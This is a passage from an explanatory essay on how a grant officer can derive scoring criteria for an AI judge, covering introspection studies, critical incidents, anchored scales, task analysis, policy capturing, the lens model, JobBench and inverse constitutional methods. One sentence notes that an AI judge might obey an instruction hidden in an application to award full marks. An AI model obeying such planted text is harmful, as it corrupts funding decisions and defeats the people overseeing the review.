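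In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms much more, though these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these traits had lowered their opinion of him, but their opinion of him had made them dislike the traits. Similarly, a reviewer who dislikes an applicant could sincerely blame a weak budget for a judgment that came from the dislike.

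Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments by asking what would plausibly have caused them, and that they are right when the true cause is plausible. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. So the experiments show that sincere explanations can be badly wrong, but not how often. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* measures this in five studies by comparing people's accounts with a statistical model of their choices.

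This matters less for the officer because she is stating what should count, not explaining why she scored an old application as she did. Polished prose may have influenced her for years even though it isn't part of the foundation's standard. But if she works out her criteria by recalling past decisions, she may write down a plausible reason that had little to do with those decisions.

Asking a principal to list her criteria assumes that she already has them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between a bet that was very likely to win a modest amount and one with a small chance of a larger prize. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the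 riskier one. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing.

Slovic also describes a choice between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have made that choice. Neither method clearly reveals what people really wanted.

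A foundation that has made grants for years probably has firmer preferences than someone pricing an unfamiliar bet. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people chose repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. But some of the criteria the officer writes down will be new even to her, and her criteria may change again once she uses them to judge real applications. Slovic quotes a paper he wrote with two colleagues, which advises people who elicit values to work "not as archaeologists" but as architects, helping to build something defensible.

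### Recognising a criterion one cannot produce

People can often recognise what they cannot describe. Polanyi mentions a file of 550 facial features, such as sets of eyes and chins, that the British police used with witnesses. A witness who could not describe a suspect's chin could still pick out the closest one. The master lists of Bond and colleagues worked similarly, and they recovered more objectives than any other remedy. So the officer's failure to list a criterion is poor evidence that the officer does not care about it.

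Recognition has the opposite weakness, because people can pick criteria that merely sound right. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. The officer could similarly tick "innovative" because it sounds like something a good funder would value. Showing her a list therefore risks contamination instead of the deficiency that can come from asking her to list criteria herself.

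An AI could easily supply the list, but someone would need to check it. MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* describes how researchers had several models draw up objectives for six real decisions, including building evacuations and pharmaceutical investments, and compared them with sets published by experts. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, report that most of the AI's objectives were reasonable individually, but that the sets were often redundant, left out important considerations and included inessential ones. The researchers tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. An AI's list is still useful as one source of ideas, if the officer sees it only after writing her own.

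### A script for the officer

A colleague can ask the principal the following questions. The order matters because seeing examples too early may narrow the principal's answers. The first three steps draw on the listing experiments. The last question in step five is meant to catch criteria that only sound right, but it has not been tested.

1. **Before she sees any examples:** "What would make an application worth funding by this foundation's standard? Write down everything that matters."
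2. **When she says she has finished:** "People usually miss about half of what matters to them on the first attempt, and what they miss is about as important as what they list. You have seven criteria. Can you find seven more?" Bond and colleagues recommend a target of roughly double the first list.
3. **When she runs out again:** "Is anything missing about the people the project serves, the team, the plan, or what happens after the grant ends?"
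4. **For each criterion:** "Why does this matter?" If a letter from a local organisation matters only as a sign of community support, she should write down community support as well.
5. **After her colleagues have made their own lists separately:** "Here is everything they named, along with some criteria from other funders and an AI. Which of these should count? For each one you tick, describe an application that should gain or lose because of it."

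## Job analysis: deriving criteria from observed work

The script draws out criteria as general statements, and people can agree to one without knowing whether it ever separated a good project from a bad one. Job analysis starts from what people actually did. It is the systematic study of what workers do in a job and what separates good work from bad, and employers use it to decide whom to hire, what to teach them and how to judge them. *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) cites an estimate that large organisations spent between $150,000 and $4 million a year on it.

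The officer could study how her grantees run projects to learn what a strong project involves, and so what the AI should look for. She could also study how her reviewers read applications to learn how a good reviewer finds those qualities in an application.

### Critical incidents

The critical incident technique grew out of the US Army Air Forces' wartime research on selecting aircrew. Flanagan (1954) presented it as a general method in *The critical incident technique*. An analyst collects reports of specific events in which someone's actions clearly helped or harmed the result, then derives the job's requirements from them. An event counts as critical only if the purpose of the act is clear to the observer and its consequences are definite.

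Byrne (2001), in *Critical incident technique as a qualitative research method*, goes through Flanagan's five steps with an example from nursing. In the grant office, they might go like this:

1. State the general aim of the activity. The officer might write, "Run a project that people still benefit from after the grant ends." Flanagan thought that planning and evaluation were impossible without such a statement.
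2. Specify which events to collect and who should report them. She could ask for events from the past five years that changed whether a project succeeded, and accept reports only from people who saw them.
3. Collect the incidents, through interviews or observation. She might ask, "Tell me about a time when something a grantee did made a project succeed or fail. What led up to it, what exactly did they do, and what happened next?"
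4. Analyse the incidents by sorting similar ones into categories. If a dozen of them turn on whether local people wanted the project, they suggest a criterion about community support.
5. Interpret the categories and report what the activity requires.

The method needs people who have seen the work closely, and it produces categories that are each based on real examples. The officer could therefore trace any criterion to the events that led to it, which she could not do if she used preference elicitation to fit a model to her choices.

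Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research*, describe how they studied workers who had coped well with change. Their first interviews averaged two and a half hours. They sorted the incidents from three interviews at a time, and they kept an incident only if the participant could give an example and explain why it mattered. A participant who said that supportive colleagues had helped, for instance, had to describe an occasion when they did. This rule would be useful in a grant office, where someone will almost certainly say "they had a strong team". The researchers also asked participants what else would have helped. Flanagan's rule is to stop when people mention no new incidents and the analyst needs no new categories.

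Sorting is the least objective step, as Flanagan acknowledged. Two analysts could put the same incidents into different categories, with no way to tell from the incidents which set was right. The definition of an incident also excludes some relevant experience. Byrne describes nursing researchers whose participants drew on accumulated experiences rather than single, clearly bounded events. Similarly, a project might slowly lose its neighbours' trust without any single event that anyone could report. And because the people reporting already know how the project ended, they may give too much credit or blame to whatever they remember happening just before.

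### From incidents to anchored scales

Two invented incidents show how reports can become criteria. In one, a reviewer gave an application for a rural clinic full marks for community support because the district mayor had written an enthusiastic letter. The foundation funded the clinic, but nobody had asked the residents, who were happy with a clinic in the next valley, and hardly anyone came. In the other, a clumsily written application to repair village wells listed a mechanic in each village and a plan for households to pay a small monthly fee for spare parts. The pumps still worked five years after the grant ended.

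These consequences appeared long after the award, and an AI judge will see only the application. So the officer has to work out what a reviewer could have noticed at the time. The clinic's application included the mayor's letter but no sign that residents wanted a clinic. The well application listed the mechanics' names and the fee. She could write two criteria from these details, each with an example of weak and strong evidence.

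| Criterion | Weak evidence (1 out of 5) | Strong evidence (5 out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Community support | A local official endorses the project, but nothing shows that residents know about it or want it. | Residents helped to plan the project, and the application explains what they changed. |
| Upkeep after the grant | The application promises that the community will maintain the equipment but gives no details. | The application names the people who will do the repairs and the source of money for parts. |

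The incidents support only the weak example for community support and the strong example for upkeep. The officer wrote the other two by imagining the opposite of each, and she should look for real incidents to replace them. Upkeep was not among the four aspects she began with, although she might have counted it as part of feasibility.

In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced a more careful version of this procedure, which became known as the behaviourally anchored rating scale. A group of experts names the dimensions of good performance and supplies incidents that illustrate each one. The analyst then shuffles the incidents, removes their labels and asks other experts to assign each one to a dimension. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, because translators check a text by having someone translate it back. The analyst discards any incident that the experts do not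 reliably assign to its original dimension. Experts then rate how good or bad the conduct in each remaining incident is. The analyst keeps the incidents whose ratings are close and places each on the scale at its average rating.

Suppose the officer has ten colleagues sort her incidents and requires seven to agree. Nine put the clinic under community support. Five put the wells under upkeep and five put them under feasibility, so she would have to discard that incident or merge the two dimensions. Discarding it could be a mistake, since the wells may have lasted because the applicant had planned the repairs and the upkeep together. Retranslation removes ambiguous examples, but also conduct that shows several good qualities at once. A funder runs the same risk by keeping only the criteria that reviewers score consistently.

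Anchors can also distort ratings. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them on scales whose examples had occurred in the lecture but were not typical of it. Their ratings moved towards the examples. Whether people read the scale before or after watching made no significant difference, which suggests that the anchors affected what they recalled, not what they noticed. An AI judge might make a different mistake by taking an example too literally, and look for a mechanic and a monthly fee in an application for literacy classes. Each anchor therefore needs a line stating the general point it illustrates.

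The officer should also be wary of borrowing another funder's anchors. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compares a Smith and Kendall-type scale borrowed from another setting with a simpler numerical scale. Raters agreed slightly better on the anchored scale and felt more confident in it, but with the simpler scale they were less lenient and distinguished better between the people they rated. The study suggests that borrowed scales may work less well because the raters did not help write them or because some of the examples do not fit. Redesigned rating forms had no consistent effect in the military research either, so much of the benefit of a scale may come from the discussion needed to build it.

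### Task inventories and the sampling of tasks

People remember incidents that stand out, so a collection of incidents covers little routine work. Analysts record routine work with a task inventory, a long list of everything people in a job might do. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how the US Air Force compiled one for each of its specialities. Analysts watched people work, did parts of the job themselves and interviewed jobholders and supervisors. They then wrote a questionnaire on which jobholders ticked the tasks they performed and, for some tasks, reported the time they spent. The version for jet engine mechanics had 559 questions about tasks, from removing turbine rotors to cutting stencils. The answers showed who did what, for how long, and on which aircraft.

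Testing a mechanic on all 559 tasks was impractical, so the military researchers narrowed the list in stages. They removed tasks that overlapped, were becoming obsolete or occurred at only a few bases. Then they removed tasks too expensive or dangerous to test, and turned a sample of the remainder into test items. Each cut made the test more practical but could leave out something important. The National Research Council warns that people may perform some critical tasks only rarely or in a crisis, and that complex troubleshooting is largely mental, so observers cannot see much of it. It adds that a job is "not a fact of nature to be stumbled upon and classified", so somebody has to decide what the job is before listing its parts.

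An inventory of grant reviewing might include reading the narrative, checking the budget, looking up the applicant's earlier grants and calling a referee. If the officer chose tasks by the time they take, reading would dominate and the call would probably be left out, even if it settles many of the hardest cases. She could guard against this by sampling from every group of tasks and adding the rare ones that her colleagues consider critical. Incidents are a good way to find these rare tasks, and *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recommends the technique partly as a complement to task analysis. The inventory still wouldn't give her a standard, because a list of tasks does not show how to tell whether they are done well.

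### Questioning experts about a past case

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding the decisions behind skilled work and the cues experts use to make them. Researchers often use the critical decision method, in which an interviewer asks an expert to choose a case where the expert's judgment made a difference, and then goes over it with them several times. The expert tells the story, and together they put the events in order and mark the points where the expert made a decision. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what else they considered, what a beginner might have missed and what would have changed their mind. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* reviews 35 studies of how experts manage particular clinical situations. Of these, 31 used interviews of this general kind and 23 used the critical decision method.

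A colleague could interview the officer about an application she rejected despite its high scores. The officer might first call the team unconvincing. When asked what she had noticed, she might recall that the letters from three villages used identical phrases, and that she had phoned one of the signers. The interview would then have identified a decision (whether to trust the letters), a cue (identical wording) and an action (checking with a signer). An AI judge can use these much more easily than a general instruction to assess the team.

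In this interview, the officer may give a plausible reason that played no part in her decision, which is the problem Nisbett and Wilson found. She can reduce the risk by looking at the old application and pointing to the passage that bothered her. The choice of case also matters because memorable cases tend to be difficult or unusual. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, researchers instead asked anaesthesia staff to talk through charted scenarios of everyday work.

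Surgeons provide the clearest evidence of how much experts leave out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all recognised as outstanding teachers, teaching colonoscopy. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons, drew up checklists of 26 essential steps and the main decisions, and compared these with what each surgeon had told the trainees.

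| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The usual explanation for these omissions is that years of practice make parts of a skill automatic, so experts can no longer consciously access them. The checklists came from interviews that a single analyst conducted with the same three surgeons. The study therefore shows that interviews can recover a lot that experts omit while teaching, but it cannot show what the interviews missed.

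*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) partly measures that. Three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening the airway, and three more surgeons helped build a reference list of its steps. While teaching, the experts omitted an average of 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. When interviewed, they described 44 per cent of the steps without prompting and 66 per cent with it, so a skilled interview with one expert still missed about a third of the procedure.

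Interviewing several experts helps, though probably less than it would if each missed different steps at random. In that case, if each missed 34 per cent of the steps, three experts together would miss only about 4 per cent (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). But the steps that are automatic for one surgeon are likely to be automatic for the others. The surgical figures may also not carry over to reviewing applications, which involves no hand movements, and much of the officer's experience may already be in words. The figures for decisions are the most relevant to her, and they were mostly worse than those for steps.

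Cognitive task analysis takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues put the work on colonoscopy at about 30 hours, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for every hour of expertise that a trained analyst captures. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a framework for assessing surgeons, allows three to six months for the analysis and typically more than 15 experts. Some versions take less work. Militello (2026) recounts how a simplified set of methods, first published in 1998, was developed for people who have not studied cognitive psychology. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* describes a project that used one interview and a survey of 13 people to analyse the insertion of a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. Its checklist had 29 steps, at least six more than published lists,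 and 39 decision points. Most of the decision points came from the survey, which added no new steps. The officer could do the same with one long interview, then send the results to her colleagues with questions about each decision.

### Which criteria are essential

These methods can easily produce more criteria than anyone could use. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way for a panel of experts to choose among them. Each expert independently marks each item as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If n of the N experts mark it as essential, the content validity ratio is:

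CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

In Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR*, N is the number of panel members who respond to the item, whatever rating they give it. The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If eight of ten experts call upkeep essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6. If only four call citing recent research essential, it is (4 − 5) / 5 = −0.2. The officer can calculate the same ratio for each item in an AI rubric.

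The formula simplifies to 2n/N − 1, so it contains no more information than the percentage of experts who agree. It is useful because it marks the halfway point and makes people set a threshold, but any threshold is unreliable with a small panel. If ten experts decided by tossing coins, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5 per cent of the time (56 in 1,024), so about two of 40 worthless criteria would reach 0.6 by luck.

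A majority can also be wrong for a systematic reason. If only four of the ten colleagues have visited a finished project, they may be the only ones who know why upkeep matters. The officer should ask about a low ratio before deleting the item, particularly when the minority has seen something the rest have not. A set of criteria could also score 1 on every item and still leave out community support.

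### How accurate job analysis is

No one has a perfect description of a job to compare an analysis with, so researchers mostly study whether different people describe the same job in the same way. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 estimates from 46 studies. Reliability between raters averaged 0.77 for specific tasks, such as cleaning teeth with a water-pick, and 0.61 for general activities, such as estimating quantity. These averages don't clearly favour concrete criteria, because the studies differed in their numbers of raters and items, which both affect reliability. When Dierdorff and Wilson adjusted the estimates to five raters and 100 items, reliability was slightly higher for general activities, at 0.38 compared with 0.31. With 25 raters and 300 items, it was higher for specific tasks, at 0.73 compared with 0.65.

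Who does the rating seems to matter more. For specific tasks, the adjusted figures with 100 items were 0.76 for five trained analysts and 0.61 for 25 jobholders. There were only ten estimates for analysts, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Part of it may also reflect real differences between jobholders, since two reviewers with the same title may handle different kinds of application. The officer should find out what each reviewer does before averaging their answers.

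High agreement can be misleading too. Morgeson and Campion reviewed research in social and cognitive psychology and identified 16 possible sources of inaccuracy in job analysis. Some, such as halo, carelessness and information overload, make answers less informative. Others inflate agreement. When a committee has to reach consensus, members may go along with the majority or a senior colleague, and an outside analyst may take the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy.

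Discussion can also push a group towards extremes. Morgeson and Campion cite a study of panels assessing job candidates. When three assessors gave the top rating of 5, the panel adopted it 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when three gave a middling 3. They also describe a job evaluation experiment in which a group that discussed a job until it reached consensus arrived at a salary of $29,540. The Delphi technique, in which people answer separately and then revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's, produced a salary of $28,600.

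Fashions within an organisation can have a similar effect without any meeting. As companies introduced teams, teamwork became prominent in their job analyses, often out of proportion to its importance in the job. A foundation that has just adopted an innovation strategy could expect to hear "innovative" in every interview. People also describe their jobs in ways that make them look good, and have more reason to when something depends on the answer. Reviewers who think the AI may replace them could make their judgments sound more complicated than they are.

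Morgeson and Campion present this as a framework for research. Most of their evidence comes from other settings, and they do not try to prove that the 16 problems occur in job analysis or estimate how large they are. Still, the precautions take little effort. The officer can collect incidents and ratings from each person separately before anyone discusses them, since averaging separate judgments is often at least as accurate as a group discussion. She can also ask what people did before asking which qualities the work requires, because Morgeson and Campion expect concrete questions about tasks to be less vulnerable to these problems than questions about abilities.

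### What changes when an AI does the judging

All these methods assume that a person will do the work. The incidents the officer collects will show the mistakes her reviewers make, such as skipping an annex late in the day or favouring an applicant they have met. An AI judge is unlikely to make these mistakes, but it could make others that no reviewer has made. It might follow an instruction hidden in an application to give full marks. It might mark an application down because it resembles nothing in earlier rounds, as the models at "la Caixa" probably did. Neither mistake would appear in the incidents she collects, however many people she interviews, because nobody in the office has seen a colleague make it.

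She can fill this gap by observing the AI's work as she would another staff member's. Her colleagues could run it on past applications and report incidents in Flanagan's form, recording what was in the application, what the model did with it and what would have followed. They could then sort these reports with the others. Some would lead to new criteria, and others only to a warning in the instructions.

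Human staff also bring a lot of unwritten common sense. If the rubric asks for a letter from a local organisation, a new reviewer will assume that the organisation must exist, that the letter must concern this project and that a polite refusal does not count. A capable model will probably assume most of this too, but the officer cannot tell in advance which parts it will miss. The surgeons' habit of naming a step without explaining it is therefore riskier with an AI. A confused trainee can at least ask, although Sullivan and colleagues note that many are reluctant to. A model scoring hundreds of applications will usually pick an interpretation and continue.

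A good rule might be to spell out an assumption only when a plausible misreading would change a funding decision, since listing every assumption would make the rubric endless. Incidents from the AI's own work could then show which others need spelling out.

### JobBench and criteria built from work duties

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests for AI agents on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's inventory of the duties in each occupation. In an earlier survey, more than 1,500 workers had rated the duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they would like an AI to take them over. Li and colleagues chose 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and a large total wage bill. Within these, they kept the duties that were rated above 3, that an agent could carry out digitally and that a grader could evaluate.

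People recruited for their knowledge of each occupation sketched tasks based on these duties, specifying the scenario, the documents to produce and the standards to enforce. For example, one highly rated duty for reporters, checking source materials for relevant facts, became a task in which the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance and identifies communities at risk. The team used AI to expand the sketches into full tasks with source files and criteria. The benchmark has 130 tasks, averaging 35.6 criteria each.

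Every criterion has to be understandable on its own, have a yes-or-no answer, refer to something a grader can verify, and be precise enough that two graders could not reasonably disagree about what to check. Li and colleagues found that ambiguity was the main reason different AI judges disagreed about the same answer. They also linked related criteria into chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and an agent earns a chain's weight only if it meets every criterion in it. Suppose a task has three chains with weights of 5, 3 and 2. An agent that fails one criterion in the heaviest chain and meets all the others scores (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. This rule prevents an agent from getting credit for a correct conclusion based on a wrong inference, but it also gives a small slip in a long chain the same score as failing the whole chain. The best of the 36 setups they tested scored 45.9 per cent.

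The team checked the tasks in three ways. An AI agent looked for inconsistencies and wrong criteria, human annotators removed weak ones, and several agents attempted each task repeatedly. Li and colleagues kept a task only if, across the attempts, the agents had met more than 90 per cent of its rubric at least once. In all, 71 per cent of the tasks passed. Across the finished benchmark, the agents had met 95.4 per cent of the rubric at least once, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the rubric is achievable.

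However, a criterion can be achievable without being important. Workers chose duties they wanted to hand over, which may be the tedious parts of a job rather than the parts that distinguish good work. Requiring that a grader be able to evaluate the result then removes duties whose quality is hard to verify. The trial attempts catch faulty criteria, but they can also remove sound ones that no agent can yet meet, so what the benchmark counts as good work depends partly on what agents can do.

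These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, which has to produce comparable scores. But the officer wants to capture her foundation's standard, so she should be more reluctant to drop a criterion that an AI cannot assess. If no model can determine from an application whether residents really want a clinic, she can leave that question out of the AI's rubric and have a colleague call the village.

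## Inferring criteria from past judgments

Lists, interviews and incidents all depend on somebody describing good work. The foundation also has years of scored applications, and the scores may reflect parts of the officer's standard that she has never put into words. "la Caixa" trained its models on a similar record, but nobody could read the resulting criteria. Other methods turn past decisions into weights, principles or a rubric that the officer can read and change.

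### Policy capturing

The oldest of these methods is policy capturing. A person rates many cases using the same cues, or information that might affect the rating. An analyst then fits an equation that predicts the ratings from the cues. In an early example, two stockbrokers rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in financial reports (Slovic, 1968, *Analyzing the Expert Judge*).

The officer could do the same in four steps:

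1. She chooses the cues. She starts with need, feasibility, record and community support, and adds polished prose because she suspects that it sways her.
2. A colleague scores a set of applications on each cue without seeing her ratings.
3. She gives each application one overall rating. This takes patience: in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined, the average judge made 88 ratings.
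4. An analyst runs a regression, which finds the weights that predict her ratings with the smallest total squared error.

The equation is:

Yₛ = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + eₛ

Yₛ is the officer's rating, X₁ to Xₖ are the k cues, b₁ to bₖ are their weights, and eₛ is the part of the rating that the cues do not predict. The weights are comparable if the analyst first rescales the ratings and every cue to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the invented result below, the cues are independent of one another, and the last column shows how the officer divided 100 points among them beforehand.

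| Cue | Fitted weight | Share of all weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.50 | 28% | 30% |
| Feasibility | 0.40 | 22% | 25% |
| Record | 0.30 | 17% | 20% |
| Community support | 0.20 | 11% | 25% |
| Polished prose | 0.40 | 22% | 0% |

Polish counts as much as feasibility in her ratings, although the foundation's standard treats it as contamination, and community support counts less than half as much as she said it did. When cues are independent, the squared weights add up to the share of variance the equation explains, which is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.70. The other 30 per cent comes from inconsistency or from things she noticed outside the five cues.

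The regression can only weigh the cues the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out polish, its influence may be included in another cue's weight. Suppose polish correlates only with feasibility, at 0.5, because well-run organisations both plan and write well. The fitted weight of feasibility would then rise from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60, and the officer's taste for good prose would look like a concern for sound plans. The analyst can avoid this by inventing applications that pair excellent plans with clumsy prose as often as with polished prose, though some of them will seem odd.

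A weighted sum also misses rules such as "community support counts only if the plan can work". Both of Slovic's stockbrokers relied substantially on such combinations of factors. An analyst can add terms for these combinations but needs more ratings to estimate them.

### The lens model

The regression describes how the officer judges, not whether she judges well. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model adds the other half. It places the cues between the judge and the true answer, and an analyst fits a second equation that predicts the true answer, Yₑ, from the same cues. The lens model equation then breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

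rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true answer.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the true answer and the best prediction of it from the cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the best prediction of them from the cues. It is high when the judge applies the same weights consistently.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the judge's weights resemble the right ones.
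- C is the correlation between the errors of the two equations. It is above zero when the judge picks up something real that the equations miss, such as three letters of support with identical wording.

Suppose again that the foundation's standard is the plain sum of need, feasibility, record and community support. These four cues fully determine the standard, so Rₑ is 1 and the second term disappears. Rₛ is √0.70 = 0.837. The covariance of the officer's fitted equation with the standard is 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.40. G is this covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, or 1.40 / (√0.70 × 2) = 0.837. So her ratings correlate with the standard at 0.837 × 1 × 0.837 = 0.70.

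If the foundation used the fitted equation in her place, the equation would apply her weights the same way every time. Rₛ would become 1 and the correlation would rise to 0.84, even though it would still reward polish.

### Stated and fitted weights

Fitting weights to past judgments is necessary only if people cannot report their own weights accurately. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, were pessimistic about whether people can. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, replied that this pessimism was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been. Earlier reviews had emphasized "serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights", but many newer studies had found close agreement.

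The results in their review vary a lot, and experience seems to be one reason. In a 1972 study of stock ratings, students' average stated weights correlated at 0.79 with their fitted ones, while professional stockbrokers' correlated at only 0.34. In a study of job preferences, fitted weights predicted the ratings of people with experience of the jobs better than their stated weights did (0.80 against 0.62). For people without experience, stated weights did better (0.67 against 0.41). Slovic thought the stockbrokers' correlation was low because their judgments had become automatic, which is also the usual explanation for what surgeons omit when they teach. The officer's stated and fitted weights will probably differ as the stockbrokers' did.

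Comparing the weights can exaggerate the problem, because quite different weights often produce similar scores. John and Edwards therefore recommend comparing the scores. In one study they describe, stated weights accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in people's ratings of financial aid applicants, and fitted weights for 80 per cent. For graduate school applicants, who had seven attributes instead of three, the figures were 53 and 66 per cent. The officer's stated and fitted weights in the table give scores that correlate at 0.85. The correlation rises to 0.97 if she deletes polish from the fitted set, so most of the difference between the two sets of scores comes from polish.

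A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that people lack insight, because these studies compare two reconstructions, one from the person's decisions and one from the person's description, and either could be wrong (Rakow, 2014, *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*). For example, if the officer rejects every unworkable plan regardless of its other merits, she can't describe her policy accurately by dividing 100 points among criteria, however well she understands it.

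Evidence from other methods is mixed. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised the policies they had stated no better than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. But *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* concludes that people often do know how they made multi-attribute choices. Its participants were also more accurate than informed observers, which suggests that they were not merely guessing at plausible causes, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued people do.

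Neither set of weights should automatically take precedence, since the fitted weights describe what the officer did and the stated weights describe what she endorses. A colleague could show her the applications whose scores differ most between the two sets, such as a well-written one with little local backing that she rated highly, and ask whether she would defend the rating today.

### Replacing the judge with a model of the judge

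In psychology, bootstrapping means replacing a person with a model fitted to that person's judgments. Across 259 judgment tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth report an average correlation with the true answer of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of those judges. The second figure is G × Rₑ, the correlation judges would have achieved by applying their own weights with perfect consistency. It does not come from testing the models on new cases. Most of the tasks took place in laboratories.

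The gain is smaller in work like the officer's. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) is limited to 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and gave judges no feedback. The models' average advantage over the judges was 0.07. It was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It was also 0.03 in the four tasks where the "true answer" was somebody's judgment, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23 in a subset of the studies, so the size of the gain is unsettled.

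Even a clear gain would not show that the fitted weights are right. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that random linear models also outperform real judges. Much of the benefit apparently comes from applying some sensible set of weights consistently. An AI judge that applied the officer's stated criteria consistently to every application might therefore provide most of the benefit without any fitting.

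### Principles from pairs of choices

Policy capturing needs somebody to supply the cues. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model propose them. In Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts from pairs of texts with a record of which one somebody preferred, and looks for the list of at most n principles that lets a model reproduce the largest share of those preferences. It has five steps:

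1. **Generate.** A model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the politer text.
2. **Cluster.** A program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. **Sample.** It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. **Test.** A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For every pair, it picks the first text, picks the second, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
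5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that do not help to reproduce the choices, and those relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the others by correct picks minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, performance fell on every dataset they tested, so a model's plausible explanations of individual choices are not enough.

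The ranking favours principles that apply often over principles that are reliable. Over 100 pairs, a principle that applies to all of them and is right 60 times scores 60 − 40 = 20, while one that applies to 15 pairs and is right every time scores 15. Few pairs would involve a forged letter of support, so a principle about forgery would probably disappear, and the officer would have to add it by hand.

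To test the method on human preferences, Findeis and colleagues used a dataset on which GPT-4o already agreed with people fairly well, and the principles added nothing. They then reversed every preference. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the choices it had not seen. With a constitution drawn from 65 other pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent. So the method can recover a standard that contradicts the model's default judgments. But if the AI judge already agrees with the officer without any principles, as GPT-4o did with people in the first test, high agreement afterwards is no evidence that the principles are hers, so she should always run the judge without them as well.

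The same procedure can reveal unintended habits. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out those that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 preferences from three datasets. Where a principle applied, preferring an overly long response matched 57 per cent of choices in one dataset and 58 per cent in another, while preferring a numbered list matched more than 70 per cent in two of the three. These matches do not prove that people chose the responses because of their length or their lists.

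### Rubrics from reviewers' comments

A choice between two applications reveals only which one the officer preferred, while a comment in the margin also gives a reason and points to a passage. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, use such comments to build a rubric. A language model first reads a set of commented documents and drafts criteria. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and in how much detail, and how it differs from neighbouring criteria, with examples. The draft then goes through a loop:

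1. **Predict.** A model receives a document, the passage that the reviewer commented on and the rubric. It writes the comment it expects and lists the criteria it used.
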